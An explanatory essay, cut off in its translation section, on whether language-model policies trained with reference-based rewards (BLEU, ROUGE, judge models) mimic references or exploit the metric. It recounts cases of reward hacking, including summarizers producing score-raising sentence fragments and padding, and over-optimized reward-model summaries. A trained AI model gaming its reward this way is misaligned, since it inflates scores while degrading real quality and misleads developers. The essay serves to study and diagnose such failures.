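# Do policies copy the reference answer when a reference-based judge supplies the reward?

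## What a reference-based reward measures and why copying can pay

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, some procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and an optimizer adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely. For arithmetic, a short program can compute the reward by checking a number. A question such as "What does this drug do to blood pressure?" has many acceptable answers, and paying people to grade every attempt costs too much. Some developers therefore store one good answer to each prompt, written by a person or a stronger model, and reward the model being trained for coming close to it.

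The reference answer is a stored text, called the gold answer when it is only a short fact such as a name or a quantity. A reference-based reward comes from comparing the model's answer with this text. In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) write an ordinary reward as a function R(q, r) of the question and the response, and a reference-based reward as R(q, gt, r), where the extra input gt, the "ground truth", is the reference.

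The reference answer ties the score to something outside the model, which should make a wrong dosage or date less likely to be scored as right. But reference answers also have a length, layout, tone and usual way of opening that have nothing to do with being right, and a model that trains against thousands of them could pick up those features without becoming more accurate. Reference mimicry is the tendency to reproduce the phrasing, structure or length of reference answers beyond what correctness requires.

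### The training loop

The policy is the model being trained, and the starting model is the policy before reinforcement learning begins. A common way to update the policy is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. One GRPO step works as follows.

1. The trainer takes a prompt and samples several answers to it from the policy. The answers differ because the policy picks each word partly at random. The *DeepSeekMath* team sampled 64 answers per question; Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, who trained on open-ended questions, sampled four.
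2. A scorer compares each answer with the reference for that prompt and returns a reward.
3. The trainer turns the rewards into advantages, which say how each answer did against the rest of its group: advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. The optimizer makes every word of an answer with a positive advantage more likely, and every word of an answer with a negative advantage less likely.

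Every word in an answer gets the same advantage, so a stock phrase at the start gets as much credit as the fact in the middle.

GRPO also limits how far one step can move the policy, and its original form penalizes the policy for drifting away from an earlier copy of the model, usually the starting model. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) drops the penalty on the grounds that a rule-based checker of final answers stays accurate however much the policy changes. That assumption isn't safe for a word-matching score or a language-model judge.

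The older use of reference answers is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to copy the reference text by predicting it word by word. SFT can teach the model a phrase it would almost never have produced by itself, whereas GRPO only strengthens or weakens what appears in the policy's own samples. If a policy sounds like the references after reinforcement learning, that is because training favored those of its own attempts that resembled them.

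### BLEU and ROUGE

The simplest scorers are overlap metrics, which count the word sequences that an answer shares with the reference. The two standard metrics were designed to evaluate finished systems, long before anyone used them to train large language models.

*BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) introduced an inexpensive substitute for human judges of machine translation. It is based on the premise that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one. BLEU measures closeness through n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, it computes a precision pₙ, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in a reference. A word can match only as often as the reference contains it. Without that cap, the candidate "the the the the the the the" would have perfect single-word precision against the reference "The cat is on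 the mat"; the cap lowers it to 2/7.

Precision alone would favour very short candidates, since "of the" matches perfectly and conveys nothing. BLEU therefore multiplies by a brevity penalty BP. With c for the candidate's length and r for the reference's:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c > r, and BP = e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

An answer half as long as the reference has r/c = 2, so the brevity penalty multiplies its score by e^(1−2), about 0.37, however good its matches. An answer twice as long as a single reference gets no brevity penalty, but at most half of its words can match, so its BLEU cannot exceed 0.5. The score therefore peaks when the answer is as long as the reference.

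Papineni and colleagues write that a high-scoring translation must match the references "in length, in word choice, and in word order". In a short companion piece, *Machine Translation Evaluation*, Papineni (2002) calls the brevity penalty a "cheating detector" and notes that high-scoring translations tend to splice together snippets of the references. The metric defined quality as closeness to the reference, which worked well for comparing translation systems.

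BLEU worked under conditions that a training reward need not meet. Papineni and colleagues warn in a footnote that BLEU has to agree with human judgment only on average over a whole test corpus, and that scores on single sentences often will not. For example, if a system writes "East Asian economy" where every reference happens to have "economy of East Asia", none of the longer n-grams match. They argue that this unfairness cancels out because it affects every system in the comparison alike and because several translators with different styles wrote the references. One reference per sentence can be enough, they add, if the test corpus is large and the translations do not all come from the same translator. A reward scores one answer at a time, often against one reference, and in a modern dataset a single language model may have written every reference, so that its habits bias every comparison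 in the same direction.

Competent work also scores far below the maximum. On 500 sentences with two references each, the better of two human translators reached a BLEU of 0.2571, and the best machine system at the time reached 0.0930. This does no harm in evaluation, because the ranking is still right. But an optimizer will keep raising the score past 0.26 for as long as it can, and the surest way to do that is to make the output more like the references.

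For summaries, Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, turned the question round and asked how much of the reference turns up in the candidate. The variant that later became a popular reward is ROUGE-L, which rests on the longest common subsequence (LCS): the largest number of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a reference of m words and a candidate of n words, recall is LCS/m and precision is LCS/n. If both count equally, their harmonic mean comes to

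ROUGE-L = 2 × LCS / (m + n)

which reaches 1 only when the two texts are identical. Lin allows other weightings, and in the summarization contests of the time ROUGE-L counted recall alone. A reward of that kind puts no price on length at all, so a policy could raise it by padding. What a policy can gain from an overlap metric depends on such settings, and two papers that both report "training on ROUGE" may not have trained on the same thing.

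### A worked example

Take the reference "The drug lowers blood pressure in adults." It has seven words. The scores below ignore capitals and punctuation.

| Answer | Correct? | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug lowers blood pressure in adults | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The drug raises blood pressure in adults | no | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| In adults the drug lowers blood pressure | yes | 0.71 | 0.71 |
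| Adults who take it see their blood pressure fall | yes | 0.25 | 0 |

The wrong answer shares six of its seven words with the reference, in order, so its ROUGE-L is 2 × 6 / (7 + 7) = 6/7, about 0.86. The last answer is correct, but its longest common subsequence is "blood pressure". "Adults" occurs in both texts, yet at opposite ends, so it cannot join the sequence. That gives 2 × 2 / (7 + 9) = 0.25. The BLEU of the same answer is zero because it shares no run of three words with the reference, and one zero precision wipes out the product. (Implementations for training usually add a small smoothing term, which lifts the zero slightly.)

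The sentence in the third row has the same seven words and the same meaning as the reference, yet ROUGE-L scores it below the sentence that states the opposite. BLEU ranks those two sentences correctly but fails on the paraphrase.

Lin, however, gives an example that ROUGE-L ranks correctly. Against the reference "police killed the gunman", it gives "police kill the gunman" 0.75 and "the gunman kill police" 0.5, and he concludes that the measure can work reliably on single sentences. The error in his example is about who did what to whom, which shows up in the word order, while the error in the drug example is a single verb in a seven-word sentence.

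Overlap with a reference can also reflect factual correctness. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used BLEU as a GRPO reward for instruction following. They show two answers to a request for the world population in 2000, written in both Ukrainian and English. The answer with a BLEU of 0.18 contains the figure 6.1 billion and labels for both languages, as the reference does, while the answer with a BLEU of 0.10 gives a wrong figure. But they found that BLEU did poorly on mathematics and reasoning questions, probably because the same expression can be written in many forms, so how well overlap tracks correctness depends on how many ways a correct answer can be written.

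### What a judge compares

A reference-guided judge is a language model that has the reference answer in its prompt and returns a verdict on the policy's answer. Unlike word counting, it can recognise that "see their blood pressure fall" means "lowers blood pressure". The kind of verdict determines how much style can influence it.

In an equivalence check, the judge decides whether the answer agrees with the reference. Yan and colleagues test this format, which suits short gold answers. Style should not matter, because all correct answers get the same reward. But the judge can make mistakes. The best judge in their comparison, gpt-oss-120b, agreed with human labels on about 96% of 2,000 ordinary cases and about 88% of 1,000 cases selected because models disagreed about them. Larger models accepted wrong answers more often than they rejected right ones. In training, the policy can learn to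 produce any kind of wrong answer that the judge accepts, and a judge that defers to a faulty reference will also reward the reference's mistakes.

Long answers can't be judged simply right or wrong, so developers often ask for a grade from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. A smaller network can also do the grading. Li and colleagues built PrefBERT, a learned metric (a neural network trained to score a text against a reference) with 150 million parameters. They trained it on 19,000 examples, each containing a reference, an answer and a rating from 1 to 5, and it outputs a score between 0 and 1. Unlike a yes-or-no check, a grade can distinguish a thorough answer from a superficial one. But two equally good answers can also get different grades because only one has headings.

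In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives the reference and two answers and picks the better answer. The reference helps it choose when one answer is wrong. If both are right and the format does not allow a tie, the judge has to choose on some basis other than correctness, and resemblance to the reference is an obvious candidate.

### How a policy can copy a text it never receives

The reference goes to the scorer and never enters the policy's prompt, so the policy gets only one number from it per sampled answer. Li and colleagues trained on their data once, sampling four answers per prompt, so each reference produced four numbers. That is too little information to reconstruct a paragraph, so a policy could not realistically memorise individual references in a run like theirs. Many passes over a small dataset would give the policy more information about each reference.

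The patterns that can build up during training are those that raise the reward on many prompts. Suppose that the references in a medical dataset are mostly seven words long and mostly take the form "The drug … in adults". The answer "The drug causes severe headaches in adults" has a ROUGE-L of 4/7, about 0.57, against the blood-pressure reference. It doesn't answer the question, yet it scores more than twice as high as the correct paraphrase. If one of a handful of samples happens to fit this frame, it scores above the group's average, and training makes all its words more likely. The frame then spreads to other prompts because the same weights produce those answers too, whereas the fact about blood pressure helps on only one prompt.

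The policy learns what the references have in common, such as their usual length, layout and stock phrases. Length is the easiest to find, since any policy can write more or less. Chang and colleagues took pairs of answers and measured how often BLEU gave the higher score to the one human users preferred, using references from different models. Agreement was 69.5% with references from Gemini-2.5-Pro, which were about 4.5 times as long as the answers, and above 72% with references from Claude-3.7-Sonnet, which were about 1.6 times as long. Across reference models, agreement tended to fall as the gap in length grew (a correlation of −0.78). They suspect that the many unmatched n-grams obscure the signal.

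The brevity penalty may create a further problem for training. An answer at 1/4.5 of the reference's length has its score multiplied by e^(−3.5), about 0.03. If the answer doubles in length, the factor rises to 0.29. The average precision of its matches would have to fall more than ninefold to cancel that gain, so almost any padding would raise the score.

The features that references share can be worth copying. References written by a strong model may be direct, well organized and careful with facts, and a policy that picks up those habits has improved. Chang and colleagues argue that BLEU agrees with human preferences because it rewards factual content and proper formatting. But the reward can also reinforce empty habits, and the reward curve looks the same in both cases.

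### Small differences, full-sized updates

Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives style a second way to affect the update. With right-or-wrong rewards, the division is fairly harmless. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that if k of G answers are correct, the update pushes from the incorrect answers toward the correct ones with a strength of √(k(G − k))/G, which is the standard deviation of the rewards. This strength is zero when all the answers are right or all are wrong, so the policy learns nothing from the group. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that all correct answers in a mixed group have the same advantage, so the reward does not favor one correct answer over another.

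Grades change this. Suppose a judge gives four equally correct answers 7, 7, 7 and 8, with the extra point for a layout like the reference's. The mean is 7.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the advantages are −0.58 for each 7 and +1.73 for the 8. Three wrong answers and one right one, with rewards 0, 0, 0 and 1, get the same advantages, as would grades of 7.00, 7.00, 7.00 and 7.01. After the division by the standard deviation, the advantages don't show whether the answers differed in layout or correctness.

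*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposes leaving the division out for a related reason. The division gives extra weight to questions on which the rewards hardly differ. It makes the four grades above count as much as a group with grades 2, 2, 2 and 8. Without it, the four grades above yield −0.25 and +0.75, while the other group yields −1.5 and +4.5, six times as much.

Work on other rewards gives evidence that the effect matters in practice. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as true quality plus noise and finds that dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies tiny differences when the rewards are noisy and close together. Removing the division improved results in that setting but made little difference with right-or-wrong rewards in mathematics. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) studies recommendation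 models whose reward is the share of 40 people who named an item. If one item in a group has a single vote and the rest have none, that item can get the same advantage as one that all 40 people named. One such run diverged, but another with a control on length trained normally, and the paper calls the fortyfold amplification a worst case. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) reports that when a group has only two answers, their advantages depend on which has the higher reward, not on the size of the difference.

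Random noise in a judge is less dangerous than a steady preference for one layout. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that noise can flip the sign of an advantage, most often for answers near the group's average. Because these flips go both ways, they partly cancel over thousands of groups, but the effect of a steady preference does not.

Correctness still has the most influence when it varies within a group. Grades of 2, 7, 7 and 8 produce advantages of −1.71, +0.43, +0.43 and +0.85, so the wrong answer gets the largest adjustment, though the correct answer in the favoured style gets twice the advantage of the other two. Style becomes the main influence when the answers are all right or all wrong. A policy that is right half the time produces such a unanimous group of four for one prompt in eight, and a policy that is right 90% of the time does so for about two in three. Bay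 and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups at 44% for groups of eight on Big-Math, a set of some 216,000 problems with known solve rates. A right-or-wrong checker produces no update from these groups, but a graded judge would produce a full-sized one whenever its grades differ at all. If every answer is wrong, the grades may reflect partial progress, which is worth rewarding. There is less difference in quality for them to reflect when every answer is right, and such groups become more common as the policy improves.

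### Telling copying from improvement

The reward can rise because the policy mimics the references, exploits the judge, or really improves. A policy exploits the judge when it raises its score through features that are neither correct nor typical of the references, such as a phrase the judge happens to accept. To tell these apart, we need measures of closeness to the references, such as n-gram overlap and the length ratio (the policy's average length divided by the references'), and a measure of quality or correctness that isn't part of the reward, such as human ratings or an exact verifier.

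| Outcome | Closeness to the references | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Reference mimicry | overlap rises, length ratio moves toward 1 | flat or falling |
| Judge exploitation | flat, or moving away | flat or falling |
| Real improvement | may rise somewhat | rising |

One training run can show all three at once, and every cell of the table needs careful interpretation. A metric used as the reward cannot also be used as evidence. If the policy was trained on ROUGE-L, a higher ROUGE-L shows only that optimization raised the reward. This is how some early summarizers could achieve record scores while producing text that people found harder to read.

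Overlap with the reference also rises as answers become more accurate, because a correct answer shares names and numbers with a correct reference. Mimicry is the overlap beyond what correctness explains. One can look for it by comparing only answers that were correct both before and after training, or by measuring overlap with the references for other prompts, which removes most of the shared content but keeps the shared style.

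Answer length can change for reasons unrelated to any reference. The original GRPO formula divides each answer's contribution by its length. According to *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, this penalizes long wrong answers less per word than short ones, so wrong answers tend to grow longer. The paper found the same division in all five open-source implementations it examined of PPO, an older algorithm. A change in the length ratio can be attributed to the references only if it does not also appear in a second run with the same optimizer and a different reward.

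The independent check can have the same weakness as the reward. In the data of Chang and colleagues, choosing the longer of two answers agreed with human users 65.1% of the time, compared with 74.2% for BLEU with five references. A policy that has only learned to write longer answers may therefore win human comparisons too. Exact verifiers avoid this problem where they exist. Elsewhere, the test has to hold correctness fixed. *One Bias After Another* (2026) does this for reward models. It uses sets of three answers to a mathematics question (one concise and correct, one incorrect, and one verbose and correct) and checks whether verbosity alone ever leads the scorer to prefer the incorrect answer.

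## Summaries trained on ROUGE

Summarization was an early test of reference-based rewards, and in several of the experiments people also read the summaries. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a news summarizer to raise its ROUGE-L and then asked human raters how readable and relevant its summaries were. They trained on about 287,000 CNN and Daily Mail articles, each with one reference summary made from the bullet points on the news site. After trimming, the articles averaged 632 tokens (words and punctuation marks) and the references averaged 53.

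The policy was a small recurrent network that writes a summary one word at a time, either choosing each word from its vocabulary or copying it from the article. Paulus and colleagues first trained it by SFT on the reference summaries and then by reinforcement learning. They added reinforcement learning for two reasons. During SFT the network always continues a correct text, but in use it continues its own, so its errors accumulate. SFT also gives no credit to a good summary that orders its points differently or uses other words, while ROUGE gives some.

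### Self-critical training

The reinforcement learning method came from work on image captions. For each article, the policy writes one summary by sampling and a second one greedily, always taking the most probable word. ROUGE-L scores both against the reference, and the difference decides the update:

advantage = r(sampled summary) − r(greedy summary)

The reward r is a summary's ROUGE-L score, and the advantage is the sampled summary's r minus the greedy summary's. The loss is the negative of the advantage times the summed log-probabilities of the sampled words. If the sampled summary scores 0.40 and the greedy one 0.35, the advantage is +0.05, and the optimizer makes the sampled summary more likely. If the scores are reversed, the advantage is -0.05, and the optimizer makes the sampled summary less likely.

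The greedy summary's score is the baseline, so the policy improves by producing summaries that score higher than its usual output for the article. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016) introduced the method in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* because it needs no second network to predict rewards. They trained on CIDEr, a metric that compares a caption with human-written ones, and raised the best published CIDEr score on a standard test from 104.9 to 114.7. As in most such work of the time, they used the same metric for the training reward and the test score.

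GRPO follows the same idea but uses the average reward of a group of samples as its baseline. *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Image Captioning* (2025) applies it to the task for which Rennie and colleagues designed self-critical training. Luo's *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (2020) got better results than the greedy baseline by using another baseline, without extra computation. Two features of self-critical training matter for copying. It doesn't divide by a standard deviation, so a tiny difference in ROUGE-L gives a tiny update. But like GRPO, it gives all words of a summary the same credit, including any stray words at the end.

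### Higher ROUGE, lower readability

Paulus and colleagues compared a policy trained with SFT alone, one trained with reinforcement learning on ROUGE-L alone, and one trained on a mixture of the two losses. They report ROUGE scores multiplied by 100. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
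|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The last two columns show human ratings of summaries of 100 randomly chosen test articles. Five crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 10 for readability (how well written it was) and relevance (how well it captured the important parts of the article). The workers did not know which system had written each summary.

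Reinforcement learning alone raised ROUGE-1 by almost three points, a large gain in that field. (Using the first three sentences of the article as the summary scored 39.2, more than the policy trained by SFT.) The same training lowered readability by 2.6 points and relevance by 0.8. The paper's abstract reports a ROUGE-1 score of 41.16 and higher-quality summaries in human evaluation, but these results belong to different versions of the policy. Raters found the version that scored 41.16, a record, the hardest to read. On a second dataset, from the New York Times, reinforcement learning alone raised ROUGE-1 from 44.26 (the better of two SFT versions) to 47.22, but nobody rated those summaries.

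### Why fragments score well

One printed example shows what readers disliked. The article is about the racing driver Jenson Button, whose car failed before the start of the Bahrain Grand Prix. The SFT policy's summary has a ROUGE-1 of 41.58, the mixture's has 44.00, and the summary from reinforcement learning alone has 50.00. This last summary opens with two fluent sentences, taken almost word for word from the article, and then continues: "Button has out-qualified. Finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at Bahrain. Lewis Hamilton has." More fragments follow, and it ends "In. . . And. ."

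Most of the score comes from the fragments. Of the 28 words in the two fluent sentences, 13 also occur in the reference, compared with 16 of the 25 words in the fragments. The reference has 61 words if hyphenated words count as two, so ROUGE-1 for the whole summary is 2 × 29 / (61 + 53), or about 0.51. This is close to the printed figure (the official script treats word endings and hyphens somewhat differently). Without the fragments, ROUGE-1 would be 2 × 13 / (61 + 28), or about 0.29. On ROUGE-L, the actual reward, the fragments raise the score from about 0.22 to 0.37.

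The policy received the article but not the reference. The article says that Hamilton had out-qualified and finished ahead of Rosberg at every race that season, and the reference repeats this almost unchanged. The fragments are pieces of that sentence, with Button wrongly put in Hamilton's place. Whoever wrote the reference had probably taken some phrases from the article, so a policy that keeps adding pieces of the article will reproduce some of them.

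The formula for ROUGE-L, 2 × LCS / (m + n), shows when another piece pays. Adding one word always increases the summary's length n by 1, and with some probability p it also increases LCS by 1. The expected score rises if

p > LCS / (m + n) = ROUGE-L / 2

At a ROUGE-L of 0.39, adding a word raises the expected score if the word has more than about a one-in-five chance of extending the match with the reference, whether or not it is part of a sentence. In the Button example, 11 of the 25 words in the fragments extend the match.

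This may also explain why, when Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-2 as the reward, the policy's summaries almost always reached the maximum length and often broke off mid-sentence. ROUGE-2 scores are much lower, around 0.15, and if the reward weighted precision and recall equally, as their reported scores do, the same calculation puts the threshold at about 0.075. An extra word would then raise the expected reward if it had more than about a one-in-thirteen chance of completing a word pair shared with the reference, and most words in a news summary have at least that chance.

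The decoding procedure may have made the fragments look worse. At test time, Paulus and colleagues prevented the policy from writing any three-token sequence more than once in a summary, because reference summaries almost never repeat one. A policy that continues writing but can't repeat a sequence could produce strings such as "In. . . And." But the other two versions followed the same rule, so it cannot explain the difference in ratings.

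### Exploiting the metric without copying the reference

The policy learned to produce words that are likely to occur in the reference, in roughly the right order, which is what ROUGE-L counts. It did not learn to mimic the references, which in this dataset are short news bullets in complete sentences. A policy that had learned their phrasing and structure would write similar sentences and would not stop after "Lewis Hamilton has".

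A repetition of the experiment supports this reading. Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019), in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, trained a different summarizer on the same news data with ROUGE-L as the reward. ROUGE-1 rose from 42.24 to 45.62 and ROUGE-L from 37.44 to 41.60, but ROUGE-2 fell from 17.78 to 16.30. ROUGE-2 counts matching pairs of adjacent words, while ROUGE-L allows gaps between the shared words, so ROUGE-2 should have risen if the policy had picked up the references' phrases. In the experiment of Paulus and colleagues, ROUGE-2 did rise by about one point under reinforcement learning alone, but the mixture had a slightly higher ROUGE-2 with a much lower ROUGE-L.

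Scialom and colleagues also measured whether the summaries still carried the article's information. They made questions by masking names in the text and had a question-answering model look for each missing name in the summary. The overlap between the model's answers and the right ones fell from 14.91 to 13.64, and the probability it assigned to the right answer fell from 40.12 to 37.90. Some of this decline may come from bad grammar, since a question-answering model trained on ordinary prose has trouble with fragments. But three English speakers who rated summaries of 50 articles also gave slightly lower marks for relevance, 5.48 against 5.82. For readability, the ROUGE-trained policy got 2.14, compared with 7.07 for the same summarizer before reinforcement learning and 7.27 for the human references. Its summaries tended to begin sensibly and then turn into meaningless text, like the one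 about Button.

### Mixing in the supervised loss

The mixture that raters preferred in 2017 minimizes a weighted sum of the two losses:

L(mixed) = γ × L(RL) + (1 − γ) × L(SFT), with γ = 0.9984

The supervised loss can affect training more than its weight of 0.0016 suggests, because the two losses have different scales. Both sum log-probabilities over a summary, but the reinforcement learning loss multiplies its sum by the difference between two ROUGE-L scores. If that difference is 0.02, the effective weights are about 0.02 for the reinforcement learning loss and 0.0016 for the supervised loss, a ratio of 12 to 1 instead of 624 to 1. The supervised loss also pulls toward human-written text on every example, while the sign of the reinforcement learning loss varies between sampled summaries, so much of its effect cancels out.

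Paulus and colleagues expected the supervised loss to help because it trains the policy as a language model, and language models capture readability better than shared n-grams do. ROUGE does not measure whether a sentence is finished. But a policy that regularly writes "Lewis Hamilton has." must give a high probability to a full stop after "has". If that probability is 0.9, the verb that follows "has" in a reference summary gets at most 0.1, and the supervised loss on that verb is at least −ln 0.1, about 2.3. A policy that gave the verb 0.9 would have a loss of about 0.1. The supervised loss therefore penalizes fragments wherever the references show how the sentence should continue.

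Adding a small amount of literal imitation of the reference therefore fixed the problem caused by over-optimizing closeness to it. This makes sense when the failure is seen as exploitation of the metric, because SFT rewarded the good grammar in the references and ROUGE-L did not. With the mixture, ROUGE-1 was 1.6 points higher than with SFT alone, and both human ratings were about 0.3 higher. This looks like a real but modest improvement, though the paper gives no margins of error.

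The raters did not score accuracy separately, so their ratings are weak evidence of it. In the Button example, the mixture's summary is in whole sentences but contains the nonsensical statement that Button "was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain".

The remedy also did not work in the next system. Scialom and colleagues used the mixed loss in all their reinforcement learning runs, including the one whose readability fell to 2.14. They seem to have kept γ at 0.9984 for that run, since they state a lower value only for their other rewards. A weight on the supervised loss that balances the two losses for one network and one range of ROUGE differences may be far too small for another, and the supervised loss then fails to constrain the policy.

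Their other runs added the question-answering measures to ROUGE-L, with γ = 0.5. With coefficients fitted to human ratings, readability was 6.96 and relevance 6.21. With equal coefficients, which gave ROUGE-L a larger share of the reward, relevance was about the same but readability dropped to 5.94. Scialom and colleagues attribute the drop to the heavier weight on ROUGE-L. That is plausible for these two runs, but the gap between them and the pure ROUGE run could come from the better reward, the much stronger supervised loss, or both.

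### ROUGE and the quality of single summaries

Optimizing for ROUGE could not have gone so far wrong if ROUGE reliably separated good summaries from bad ones. Papineni and colleagues had warned that BLEU needs averaging over many sentences, and ROUGE has the same limitation. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) uses 2,500 summaries of 500 CNN and Daily Mail articles. Five crowd workers had rated the quality of each summary. Four systems produced the summaries, including the SFT version and the mixture from Paulus and colleagues.

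The rank correlation between ROUGE-L and the ratings was 0.27, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Böhm and colleagues then defined a summary as good if its average rating was at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 and it ranked among the best two of the five summaries for its article. Of the summaries classed as good by their ROUGE-L scores, 39% met this standard. Other reference-based scores correlated only slightly better with the ratings. BLEU reached up to 0.32, and a comparison of sentence meanings using the neural network BERT reached 0.31.

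That set did not include the fragmentary summaries from reinforcement learning alone. Scialom and colleagues used the original ratings of all three versions, which differed more in quality, and found even lower correlations with ROUGE-L, 0.13 for readability and 0.18 for relevance.

Böhm and colleagues then trained two versions of a summarizer, each with a different reward. Reinforcement learning trains only the part of the system that chooses sentences from the article, and a second network, trained by SFT, rewrites them. One version received ROUGE scores as its reward. The other received scores from a network trained on the 2,500 human-rated summaries. That network reads the article and the summary but no reference, and in cross-validation its scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.5.

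| Reward | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Human rating (1 to 3) | Rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 40.9 | 38.5 | 1.75 | 15% of articles |
| Learned from ratings | 39.2 | 37.5 | 2.20 | 75% of articles |

The human ratings come from only three raters and 20 articles, though the difference in ratings is statistically significant (p = 0.0057). The policy could not produce fragments here because it only picked whole sentences. Instead, it exploited another weakness of the metric by repeating itself. Six of the 20 summaries contained redundant sentences under the ROUGE reward, compared with two under the learned reward.

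The ROUGE-trained system also didn't match the references in length; its summaries were about 1.2 times as long. In a separate test on 30 articles, Böhm and colleagues compared a version that only extracts sentences with Refresh, another extractive system that other researchers had trained on ROUGE. Refresh wrote shorter summaries (an average of 83 tokens against 95) and had a lower ROUGE-1 (40.0 against 41.5), but raters scored its summaries higher (2.27 against 1.66). Training on ROUGE therefore did not always lead to worse summaries.

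### Choosing summaries by ROUGE or by a learned reward

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI compared ROUGE with a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two summaries people prefer, without training a policy on either score. They had a model write many summaries of the same text, then kept the one that scored highest, once using ROUGE and once using the reward model. Human judges preferred the summaries the reward model chose. ROUGE was thus a poor guide to human preference even among summaries the model already wrote, before training on the score could distort them.

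The learned reward had its own biases. The people whose preferences trained it liked longer summaries, so, according to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the policies converged on the longest length allowed, as the policy trained on ROUGE-2 had. When OpenAI controlled for length, the human preference for its models shrank. Under stronger optimization, the summaries also became ungrammatical. One over-optimized summary of a post about taking up gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". It reads no more like a human summary than the fragments about Button do.

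A commenter in GreaterWrong's thread *Learning to summarize with human feedback* also objected that the final judges seemed to be the same people who had supplied the training preferences. A reward fitted to their preferences has an advantage over ROUGE when they are also the judges, so the check was not fully independent. This objection applies less to Böhm and colleagues. Their reward came from ratings that another group had collected from crowd workers, and they recruited their own raters for the test.

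All the policies trained on ROUGE here date from 2017 to 2019. They were small recurrent networks, or were built from them, and were not pretrained as large language models. Small networks produce sentence fragments often enough for a ROUGE reward to reinforce them. Current language models rarely do, and a penalty for drifting from the starting model would make fragments rarer still. The fragments may therefore be limited to weak models, but redundancy and excess length are not, since even a fluent model can add a sentence that has a fair chance of matching the reference.

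## Translations trained on BLEU and on learned metrics

In the best-known machine translation experiments, training on BLEU mostly produced small gains that may have meant little to readers. This is milder than the common claim that training on BLEU gives high-scoring but unreadable output, as training on ROUGE did for summaries. Nonsense translations came later, when systems were trained on learned metrics.

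### Why researchers trained on BLEU

Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained a small recurrent network to translate German subtitles of TED talks into English, with BLEU as the reward. They did this partly because errors accumulate when the network continues its own text, a reason Paulus and colleagues later gave for summaries. They also did it because SFT trains the network to predict the next word, while researchers would judge the finished translation by BLEU.

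A policy that starts from random weights has almost no chance of writing a sentence with a BLEU score above zero, because it chooses each word from a vocabulary of about 23,000. Ranzato and colleagues therefore began with SFT, then used reinforcement learning with a BLEU reward on only the last two or three words of each sentence. They extended this a few words at a time, working backward, until it covered the whole sentence.

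Training with a BLEU reward raised BLEU on the test set from 17.74 to 20.73. But a method without that reward, which feeds the network some of its own predictions during SFT, reached 20.12. Most of the three-point gain may therefore come from exposing the network to its own mistakes. Ranzato and colleagues judged the translations by BLEU alone, so we can't tell from this result whether people would have preferred them.

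They also trained a headline-writing model on each metric in turn. With ROUGE-2 as the reward, BLEU fell from 8.16 to 5.80. With BLEU as the reward, ROUGE-2 rose from 13.01 to 15.1. This is some evidence that BLEU is harder to exploit than their ROUGE-2, which measured only recall.

### Google's translation system

In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) used human evaluation to test such training. They first trained large recurrent networks by SFT on 36 million English–French and 5 million English–German sentence pairs until the networks stopped improving, then refined them by reinforcement learning mixed with a little of the supervised loss.

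Because BLEU behaves badly on single sentences, they rewarded a variant called GLEU. It counts all runs of one to four words in the output and in the reference, divides the number of matching runs by each total, and takes the lower of the two fractions:

GLEU = min(precision, recall)

GLEU gives a policy little reason to write fragments. Once the output is as long as the reference, precision is the lower fraction, so it sets the score. Each further word adds four runs: the word alone, and the word together with the one, two or three words before it. If only the first of these occurs in the reference, the score falls if it was above 0.25. Under ROUGE-L, a word that extends the match always raises the score.

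The table shows results on the news sentences Wu and colleagues used as their test set. The single-model figures are averages over eight models, and the other rows combine eight models into one system. Raters fluent in both languages scored 500 English–French examples from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

| System | BLEU before | BLEU after | Human rating before | Human rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
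| English–French, single model | 38.95 | 39.92 | not rated | not rated |
| English–German, single model | 24.67 | 24.60 | not rated | not rated |
| English–French, eight models | 40.35 | 41.16 | 4.46 | 4.44 |
| English–German, eight models | 26.20 | 26.30 | not rated | not rated |

Even in BLEU, the English–German gain of about 0.4 points on the development set disappeared on the test set.

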